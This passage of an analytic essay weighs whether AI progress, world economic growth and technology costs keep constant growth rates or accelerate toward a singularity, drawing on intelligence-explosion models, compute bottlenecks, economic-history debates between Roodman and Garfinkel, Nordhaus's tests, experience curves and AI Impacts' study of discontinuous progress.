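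*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the same problem. If only the quantity of research labor mattered, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible, so it treats the range of tasks AI can do separately from how much work it does per chip.

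Slow growth in intelligence would not by itself prevent acceleration. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points each time its software doubles in quality. If the doublings come ten times as fast, the program gains points ten times as fast. The objection is much stronger if research depends on how intelligent the AI systems are, not on how many there are, and if intelligence rises only with the logarithm of A. The growth rate is then (log A)^λ/A^β. For any β above zero, the denominator grows faster than the numerator once A is large enough, so progress eventually slows.

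A more modest version of the singularity hypothesis, with a shorter or smaller burst of progress, avoids much of Thorstad's criticism. Some of its defenders consider it nearly as worrying as the stronger version, and such a burst would be enough to break a constant rate.

### What AI researchers would have to wait for

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine tenths of a computation's running time is cut to zero but the last tenth stays the same, the computation becomes only ten times as fast. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to the economy and to research. When tasks depend on each other, speeding up some makes the others more important, and growth depends on whichever essential tasks are hardest to improve.

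Their model helps explain how automation could continue for 150 years without raising the growth rate. In a simplified version, machines do the automated tasks at no cost and people spend all their time on the rest. If people are left with a tenth of the original tasks, they can do each one ten times as often, so output is ten times as high. If the share left to people shrinks by 2% a year, output grows by about 2% a year. Growth accelerates only if that share falls at an increasing rate or reaches zero.

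The condition r > 1 assumes that people no longer have to do any of the work in AI research. If they still have to do 5% of it, unlimited AI labor can make the research at most 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

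Even if AIs did all the research, they would need compute for their experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a fairly mild version of this problem, in which additional researchers always help but compute accounts for two thirds of research input. This divides the effective r by three, which lowers even their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6.

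If labor is a poor substitute for compute, the limit is stricter. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labor, both set to 1 today. Economists often combine them with a formula like

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a more negative ρ means that one input is a worse substitute for the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* takes ρ = −0.2 and finds that an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With the equal weights used here, L^ρ goes to zero as L becomes infinite, leaving R at (½)^(−5), or 32. The result is extremely sensitive to ρ, since −1 would give a limit of 2 and −0.1 a limit of 1,024.

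A 32-fold speed-up would break the current rate, but it might not last. Suppose λ and β are both 1, compute stays fixed, and software had been doubling every 4.5 months. With unlimited AI researchers, software would improve 32-fold in about six months, which would have taken almost two years at the old rate. But by then ideas would be so much harder to find that the percentage growth rate would be back where it started, and it would keep falling. After 33 months, software would be no better than if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months, so a constant-rate forecast that was badly wrong at six months would be right again.

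The evidence on how well labor can replace compute is limited. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. An explosion looked possible in the first model, but compute was a severe bottleneck in the second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

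Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. But this doesn't remove the compute bottleneck if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because better algorithms also make those runs effectively larger. Chan and colleagues think small experiments might be enough if researchers got better at using them to predict what will work at full scale, but they regard the question as open.

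### The time each round takes

A continuous equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. If a cycle always takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so a finite-time singularity is impossible.

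Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires cycles that shrink quickly enough, for example by halving each time. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit even though the cycles become arbitrarily short. Ord credits Moravec with finding this borderline. If the speed of each generation of machines is proportional to its number in the sequence, the cycles shrink too slowly for a singularity, but if speed is proportional to the square of that number, they shrink fast enough.

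The accelerating case in the table reaches this limit quite early. With r = 1.39, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Software progress could continue at that pace only if companies improved existing models without retraining them from scratch, made training much faster, or got almost six doublings from each three-month run. Chan and colleagues mention the first two possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

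Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. AI progress starts out exponential, at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once cycles can't get much shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as software approaches its limits. For example, if every cycle doubles the quality of software, shrinking cycles from 4.5 months to one month raises the rate of improvement from about sixfold a year to 4,096-fold. The shift to a faster exponential looks much like the start of a new era in Hanson's scheme.

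*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration, and that the growing difficulty of research can end it. In its model, AI progress could accelerate across companies that share improvements even if no single company could sustain the acceleration alone, so measurements taken inside one company might not show it.

Ruling out infinite growth does not make a constant rate much more likely. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does now.

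### What each side expects by 2029

People who expect a break do not generally claim that it has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would become self-accelerating if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the increase per point since early 2025 at 9%, based on a generous estimate of how much AI helps engineers. They believe the effect is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

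Chan and colleagues extrapolate current trends and tentatively expect AI to be able to carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If full automation arrived then, and r were about 1.4 with no other bottlenecks, software progress would be ten times as fast by around the middle of 2030. A lack of explosive growth in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against this view, but by 2029 its supporters should expect software to be improving noticeably faster for a given amount of compute.

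Thorstad gives no dates but expects diminishing returns and bottlenecks to slow self-improvement. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 also doubted that there would be a sharp acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that "effective compute", which combines better software with more computing power, would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave this an 8% chance. In a separate survey reported in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching roughly human level.

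Benchmark scores alone can't settle the disagreement, because AI companies are also buying more compute every year. Scores could accelerate because of the extra compute even if r were well below 1, or rise steadily while AI systems doing research made up for a slowdown in hiring. The growth of software efficiency relative to the growth of research input would be much more informative. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

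An acceleration in AI research might also not spread to other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where computers can check results quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. CRNS could then be wrong about software but still roughly right for years about medicine, energy or manufacturing.

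## Does economic and population history show a constant rate?

History can show whether steady growth is normal, though not what AI will do to research. Over the whole record, growth has clearly sped up. World population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1990, a difference too large for any plausible error in the data to explain. It is much less clear whether the rate rose smoothly or in one or two jumps. If it rose smoothly, as the hyperbolic baseline assumes, a constant rate was never more than an approximation. If it jumped, a constant rate described most of history fairly well and failed only at the jumps.

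### Estimating B

Researchers can estimate the feedback exponent B and check whether the margin of error includes zero, the value for a constant growth rate. They can also compare how well different curves fit the data, with a penalty for curves with more adjustable parameters, or fit a curve to only the early data and check how well it predicts the rest.

To estimate B, an analyst relates the growth rate in each period to the size of the population or economy at its start, as Kremer did. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. If zero is within about two standard errors of the estimate, the data are compatible with a constant growth rate.

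Roodman's estimates of B for world output are well above zero, the value that would imply a constant growth rate. The lowest of his four main estimates is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.04, which puts it about ten standard errors above zero. When he compared his model directly with an exponential version on the full series, the exponential version performed far worse.

But a positive B doesn't establish that size drives growth, because any lasting rise in the growth rate would produce one. If population had been constant until 1700 and had grown by 2% a year since, growth would have been low while the population was small and high once it was large. The regression would then find a positive B, even though a larger population never raised the growth rate within either period. To tell a smooth curve from a jump, an analyst has to check whether growth was already rising before the jump.

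### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* tests the hypothesis that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. Kremer (1993) had found population data broadly consistent with this pattern, at least until growth leveled off in recent decades. Garfinkel re-examined Kremer's series along with several newer archaeological ones, which estimate a region's population from the number of bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period.

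The population figures for earlier periods are based on very little evidence. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other published series provide little independent check because, as Roodman explains, researchers copied and adjusted each other's numbers. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for the period between 500,000 and a million years ago, but Roodman found that the area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million.

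Estimates of income are even less reliable. DeLong inferred ancient incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453 over the same period.

The evidence that population growth accelerated before the industrial era can depend on the estimate for a single year. The usual estimates are about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 430 million in 1500. They imply growth of 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.062% a year after it, which looks like acceleration. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, growth was 0.042% a year before and 0.035% after, so it did not accelerate. That population is 50% above the usual estimate, and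 the uncertainty for that year is 75% in the database that Roodman uses to weight his observations. Paul Christiano, who defends the smooth curve, accepted in a reply to Garfinkel that errors of this size could easily remove the evidence for acceleration in this period.

Roodman tested his result by shifting all the ancient output figures in the same direction. Dividing the earliest ones by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, lowered B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moved the median date of the singularity from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them instead raised B to 0.62 and moved the date to 2043. The overall acceleration is therefore robust to this kind of error. The test doesn't cover errors that differ from one date to the next, such as a single bad figure for the year 1, and these matter most for the argument about jumps.

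### Leaving out the industrial era

When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This is compatible with constant growth (B = 0) and well below the value for Kremer's proportional growth (B = 1). B became significantly positive only when Garfinkel extended the data to about 1750.

The result depends somewhat on how much weight each observation gets. Early estimates are thousands of years apart and later ones only decades. If longer intervals get more weight, B is significantly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, B is again not significantly different from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

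This is weak evidence for constant growth before 1700. The upper end of Garfinkel's interval is close to Roodman's estimate for population, so the same data are also just about compatible with a hyperbola that reaches infinity. Garfinkel concluded that researchers are in a state of "significant ignorance" about growth before modern times, and that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola.

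The archaeological series are slight evidence for jumps. In many regions they show a burst of growth followed by a flat or falling population, and the archaeologists often attribute the burst to the arrival of intensive farming. Garfinkel considered these the best-grounded data available, but gave about a one-in-three chance that they provide almost no evidence about which account is right. Christiano suspected that random fluctuations could produce similar bursts, and that researchers might be dating the start of "intensive farming" to whenever population took off. Garfinkel did not know how the researchers had defined the term.

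Garfinkel prefers separate accelerations largely because the economies worked so differently. Nomadic people can't accumulate much capital. Farmers could clear land, keep draft animals and improve their crops, but they depended on plants, muscles and wind for energy, and almost nobody was educated or did organized research. The economic historian Robert Allen has described how England moved beyond this kind of economy. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines. Cheap coal made the machines profitable to run, and by the 19th century growth could sustain itself.

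On this view, growth sped up not only because there were more people but also because the kind of economy changed. Modern countries offer some support, since their growth rates differ enormously for reasons that have little to do with population, and growth can surge when a country gets rid of bad institutions. Garfinkel did not find the case conclusive and rated the two accounts about equally plausible.

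### One curve or several

Christiano's main objection was that a series of separate exponentials has too many parameters. Extra parameters let a model fit noise, so a model can fit the data better without being a better model. Scores such as the Akaike information criterion correct for this. Under that criterion, an additional parameter improves a model's score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as likely. Roodman's model has four parameters. Three exponentials need about six (three growth rates, two dates at which growth changes and a measure of noise), so they would have to make the data more than seven times as likely as Roodman's model does to get an equal score. Christiano expected Roodman's model to do better in such a comparison on Chinese population data, which he thought the most informative series, but he did not report a formal test.

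At a coarse scale, three constant growth rates fit the population record quite well: about 0.0004% a year until 8000 BCE, 0.05% until 1700 and 0.7% since. They fit the best-measured part of the record less well. Population grew by about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1750, 0.6% from 1750 to 1950 and 1.9% from 1950 to 1990, so growth kept accelerating for centuries instead of settling at a new rate. Christiano took this as evidence for continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World an unusual boost at the start of the period.

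A smooth hyperbola also has problems, especially with income per person, which stayed near subsistence for thousands of years and then took off within a few centuries. When Roodman fitted his model to this series, he got a B of 1.7 because the rise was so sudden. But feedback that strong should have caused the takeoff much earlier. In half of the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, income becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. The model has the opposite problem with total output over a million years, because it implies only about a 2% chance that humanity would ever take off. Roodman suggests that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model omits something important, and he is sure that it omits some things.

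Data from after the model was fitted also count against it. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires world output to grow by about 55% between 2019 and 2025. Output actually grew by about 20%, or 3% a year, according to rounded figures from the International Monetary Fund. The pandemic explains only a small part of the shortfall. Six years is a short test, but the hyperbola has fit the data poorly since around 1960.

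### Does B have to equal one?

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the draft had concentrated on the wrong value of B. It mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, which means B = 1. But the formula reaches infinity for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out a singularity. Roodman suggested "Was Kremer wrong?" as a better title for a paper about B = 1. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis and admitted that the draft had switched between the two.

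Even the evidence for B = 1 depends on the method. Kremer got 1.03 for population with ordinary curve-fitting, while Roodman's model gave about half that.

Roodman is right about the mathematics, but forecasts also depend heavily on the size of B. With growth of 3% a year, the formula reaches infinity in 33 years if B is 1 but in 333 years if B is 0.1. Growth with a B of 0.1 is still hyperbolic, but it gives little reason to expect a singularity this century. We can therefore infer little about the next few decades just from B being above zero.

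Garfinkel and Roodman also had different aims. Garfinkel wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explains the Industrial Revolution. Every competing theory was also designed to explain the modern acceleration, so only the earlier data can distinguish them. Roodman wanted a forecast, so he had no reason to discard data from the last three centuries.

Roodman and Garfinkel agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past. Garfinkel granted that if the growth rate has already jumped twice, a reasonable guess is that it will more likely than not jump at least once more. So the case for separate accelerations weakens the hyperbola, mostly by removing its predicted date for a singularity, but it gives little support to the CRNS hypothesis as a long-term forecast.

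### How far fitted dates can move

The predicted singularity dates were never very secure. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) treats growth as a process in which people, ideas or tools combine to produce new ones. The shape of the growth curve depends on which combinations matter. For example, if population growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, B is 1. For output, the paper uses B = 0.5. It also refits several well-known hyperbolas to updated data.

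| Series | Earlier date | Refitted date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's list of milestones | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov's list of milestones | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 |
| World population | 2026 | 2084 ± 1 |
| Economic output | 2005 (per person) | 2048 ± 0.4 |

Refitting Panov's list gave a singularity date that had already passed when the paper came out. Bellina and colleagues attribute this to the choice of endpoint, and conclude that it is almost impossible to estimate the date reliably.

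The narrow margins for population and output are misleading, because they cover only the scatter of the data around the curve. They leave out the chance that the equation is wrong. The fitted population curve reaches infinity 64 years after 2020, so with B = 1 the population should have been growing by about 1.6% a year in 2020. It was actually growing by about 1%. Starting the same formula from the true rate moves the date from 2084 to about 2120, a change of 36 years against a stated margin of less than one. The output curve has the same problem. It requires growth of about 7% a year at the end of the data, more than twice the actual rate. (The paper's own comparison looks better because it loses a factor of two.)

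Bellina and colleagues also mention the doomsday paper's example of Charlemagne, who could have used data up to 800 CE to predict the 2026 date to within 300 years. His estimate could therefore have fallen anywhere from 1726 to 2326. Bellina and colleagues misread the example as a forecast of a singularity 300 years ahead.

A process that moves in steps need not have a singularity. When Bellina and colleagues calculate Modis's milestones one at a time, the next two fall in 2045 and 2065, on either side of the date when the smooth version of the process becomes infinite. Combining old ideas also does not always produce hyperbolic growth. The number of American patents grew quickly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since, apparently because the stock of technologies to combine grew only linearly for much of that time.

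### Nordhaus's tests

An economist can look for signs that the economy is approaching a singularity instead of extrapolating a date for one. Nordhaus (2017) proposed several such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, based on how computing could take over the economy.

His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. If the elasticity between computing and other inputs is above 1, businesses respond to the falling cost by using so much more computing that its share of their costs rises. Since computers and software can help produce more computers and software, growth then accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth depends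 on whatever computers can't supply.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is fixed and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years but never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year. The simulation reaches that rate when about 80% of income goes to capital.

He first tested consumer demand, using American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. If people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, growth in total consumption would speed up. Instead, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology did take a growing share of spending, but the data showed no consistent sign that demand for it was elastic. Even strongly elastic demand would only raise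 growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

The other six tests concern production.

| What Nordhaus examined | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Heads towards 100% | Rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
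| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Heads towards 100% | Rising, but over a century from dominance |
| Productivity gains hidden by bad measurement | Rapid gains in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration through 2014 |

Only the shares of capital and information capital pass, and both are changing slowly. On Nordhaus's trend, capital's share would rise from about 40% in 2015 to only 45% in 2026, and reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Part of the rise may come from housing or measurement problems rather than computers. The result for information capital is mixed, since software and other intellectual property grew in importance while the share of computers and related equipment recently fell.

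The test for hidden gains is a good way to check the claim, made by some people in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss most of what they produce. If businesses were buying much better technology than the statistics recorded, they should have been getting more output from their measured inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this. The test is less informative about free services that go straight to consumers, because their value would not show up in any other industry's output.

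Nordhaus's data stop in 2014 and 2015, before the present wave of AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew by about 2% a year between 2019 and 2025, close to its average since the 1940s. Output per hour is a broader measure than the one in the table because it also rises when workers get more equipment, but it too should be accelerating if a singularity is close.

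The tests are better at showing that no break had begun than at estimating when one might. In Nordhaus's model, capital improves at a fixed 10% a year. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up the research behind those improvements, which is the mechanism most people now have in mind. If AI did speed up that research, a slow trend in capital's share from 2000 to 2015 would be a poor guide to later decades.

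### What ordinary growth figures can rule out

An AI-driven break in economic growth would probably show up late in the statistics. In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, Christiano described how a small automated part of the economy could grow very quickly but hardly change total growth until that part was large.

Suppose automated businesses make up 0.1% of output and double every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy grows by 2.1% this year, 2.7% three years from now, 4.8% after five years and nearly 12% after seven. An ordinary boom could explain the growth in the third year, but the change would be obvious by the seventh.

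This example assumes that prices stay constant. If the price of automated services instead halves every time their quantity doubles, spending on them stays at 0.1% of the total. They then add only 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, however many times they double. Nordhaus makes a similar point about computing, whose enormous gains add to economic growth only in proportion to what people spend on it.

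The last stage of automation could also matter far more than the earlier ones. In Nordhaus's example of aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but after going from one to none, the number of pilots no longer limits output. Productivity growth could therefore be fairly normal while AI helps nearly every worker, even shortly before AI replaces many of them.

Growth of 2% or 3% is hard to reconcile with a sector that doubles every year and already accounts for much more than 1% of spending. It is also evidence against predictions of explosive growth by now. But it is weak evidence about how quickly AI is improving. A forecaster who expects automated research in 2028 and large economic effects a few years later would predict much the same output for 2026 as one who expects no singularity.

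## Do technologies improve at constant rates?

Records of individual technologies are shorter than records of the world economy, but much more reliable. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 could easily be wrong by half, whereas yearly prices exist for transistors, aluminum and solar panels. Researchers can therefore make thousands of forecasts from past data and measure how far off each one was, which is barely possible with economic history.

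### Time or experience

The most famous constant rate in technology is Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that this is an observed trend and not a law of nature. Forecasters also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = c₀·e^(−μt)

Here c₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of improvement. This is the CRNS hypothesis applied to one technology, with the "current rate" read as a percentage.

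The main alternative dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright studied the cost of building airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

cost = c₁·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w determines how much the product improves each time x doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If they stop making the product, it stops improving.

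The two laws usually give the same forecasts. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, then x = e^(gt), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = w·g. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by 67% in ten years under either law. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If annual production stayed at today's level, Moore's law would still predict a 67% fall over the next ten years, but Wright's law would predict only 38%.

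Such changes are rare in the data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer et al., 2013) found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of 62 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) calculated that, if Wright's law is true, it should forecast better than Moore's law only when the growth of production fluctuates a great deal. For most of the 51 products in the study, it did not. The two laws performed about equally well, even though the forecasts from Wright's law used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

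It is also hard to tell whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, since people buy more when prices fall. During the Second World War, however, governments ordered military products for reasons that had little to do with cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used wartime production to separate the effects of time and experience, and found that both mattered, in roughly similar proportions. If that holds in peacetime, part of a technology's current rate of improvement depends on production continuing to grow, much as steady economic growth seems to depend on growing research effort.

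### Thousands of forecasts from the past

In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting, as Roodman later did with world output, to test how well six formulas forecast costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A close fit to past data was weak evidence that a formula would forecast well. For example, a formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

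The choice of technology affected forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer and aluminum were much easier to forecast than most technologies. Errors also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error grew from a factor of two to a factor of five between those two dates.

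Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, also tried to predict the size of forecast errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 39% a year for transistors, 10% for solar modules and 2% for milk. For every possible starting year, they estimated each technology's rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes in cost and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

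Farmer and Lafond's most relevant result for CRNS is that their forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. The errors shrank by about as much as one would expect if each technology's rate of improvement were constant. If rates drifted, old data would be misleading, and forecasters would do better to use only the last few years. The result is good evidence that a technology's rate tends to persist for a decade or two.

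However, constant rates look somewhat better in this test than they would in a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they left out include crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few technologies had records long enough to check this.

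### A current-rate forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond's model is probably the most careful version of a current-rate baseline, because it includes an estimate of the forecast's likely error. The model is a random walk with drift: each year, the logarithm of the cost falls by μ and also moves up or down by a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so costs aren't expected to return to an old trend line, and each new forecast starts from the latest cost. Roodman treated shocks to world output in a similar way.

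Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from n yearly changes and looks h years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is

K²·(h + h²/n)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ, which recurs every year of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. With five years of data and a horizon of 20 years, they are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the current rate.

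The real errors were larger than this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year's change, which nearly doubles the variance. They chose 63% because it matched the observed errors. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 25%, which would make the error band too narrow, so the model predicts the errors well partly because it was fitted to them.

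Their example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated μ at 0.10 and K at 0.15. For 2030, h is 17, and the median forecast is 0.82·e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, and the carry-over raises it to about 1.07. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 in price. The table applies the same calculation to other years, in 2013 dollars.

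| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 | 14% |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06–$1.24 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.13 | 5% |

By late 2024, according to price surveys in the trade press, Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That price is far below the model's median but within its range. This is a weak success for the model, because the top of the range is 20 times the bottom.

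The range is so wide that solar modules could have improved more than twice as fast as before for eleven years, and a forecaster using this baseline still could not have rejected a constant rate at the usual 5% level. The price would have fallen below 6 cents by 2024 only if its logarithm had dropped by about 0.24 a year instead of 0.10.

### A century of information technology

Longer data series show a different pattern. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six series go back to the 19th century, when people stored data on punch cards and calculated with mechanical machines. The series include only record-setting technologies.

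The fitted family of curves includes the exponential as a special case. Its shape parameter is −B, where B is the feedback exponent, and B = 0 gives constant growth. In all six series, B was positive and statistically significant, and doubling times had been getting shorter, so the hypothesis of a constant rate fails over the whole period.

That doesn't establish hyperbolic growth. An exponential that switches once to a faster exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Kurzweil's preferred curve, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, did a little worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to choose between the curves, and the fitted singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Economic history has the same problem. Nagy and colleagues also warned that they had scored the curves on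 the data used to fit them, so the best-fitting curve might not forecast well.

Constant rates give good forecasts over 20 years but fail over a century. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years. A slow acceleration can easily go undetected because its effect over 20 years can fall within their model's error band. Suppose computing power per dollar is now growing by 30% a year, compounded continuously, and is on a hyperbola with B = 0.05, which reaches infinity in 67 years. An analyst who measures growth over the past 20 years will find an average of 26% a year and forecast a 190-fold improvement over the next 20. The true improvement will be about 1,250-fold. For a technology that improves this fast, Farmer and Lafond's model gives a typical error of about a factor of 6.5, so the forecast is off by only one standard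 deviation, which is too little to justify abandoning the baseline.

### Sudden jumps

A trend can also break suddenly. The research group AI Impacts looked for such breaks to learn whether AI might make a sudden leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of 100 years or more "large". A researcher also judged a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point was plainly outside it.

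The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists these events, which include the first of the great Egyptian pyramids, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The most extreme modern case is the atomic bomb. Explosives had become about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, then became more than two thousand times as powerful in one step, which equals about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

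On average, each trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years. Taken literally, that rate gives a technology a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. AI Impacts considers the default chance of any particular large jump quite low.

The figure is only a rough guide. AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps, and collected about 90 suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. But the yearly rate also averages in long stretches of ancient history when very little was happening, and nine of the ten events took place between 1858 and 1987. For a modern technology, one jump per thousand years could well be too low. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, which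 would mean a much higher yearly rate in any field that sets records often.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher expected. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the growth of British warships had looked more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace notes that ships did not continue up the curve. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

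Some jumps appear only because of how people define the record. Airplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range was long enough, the record speed for Atlantic crossings rose about fourfold, because it reflected all that earlier progress at once.

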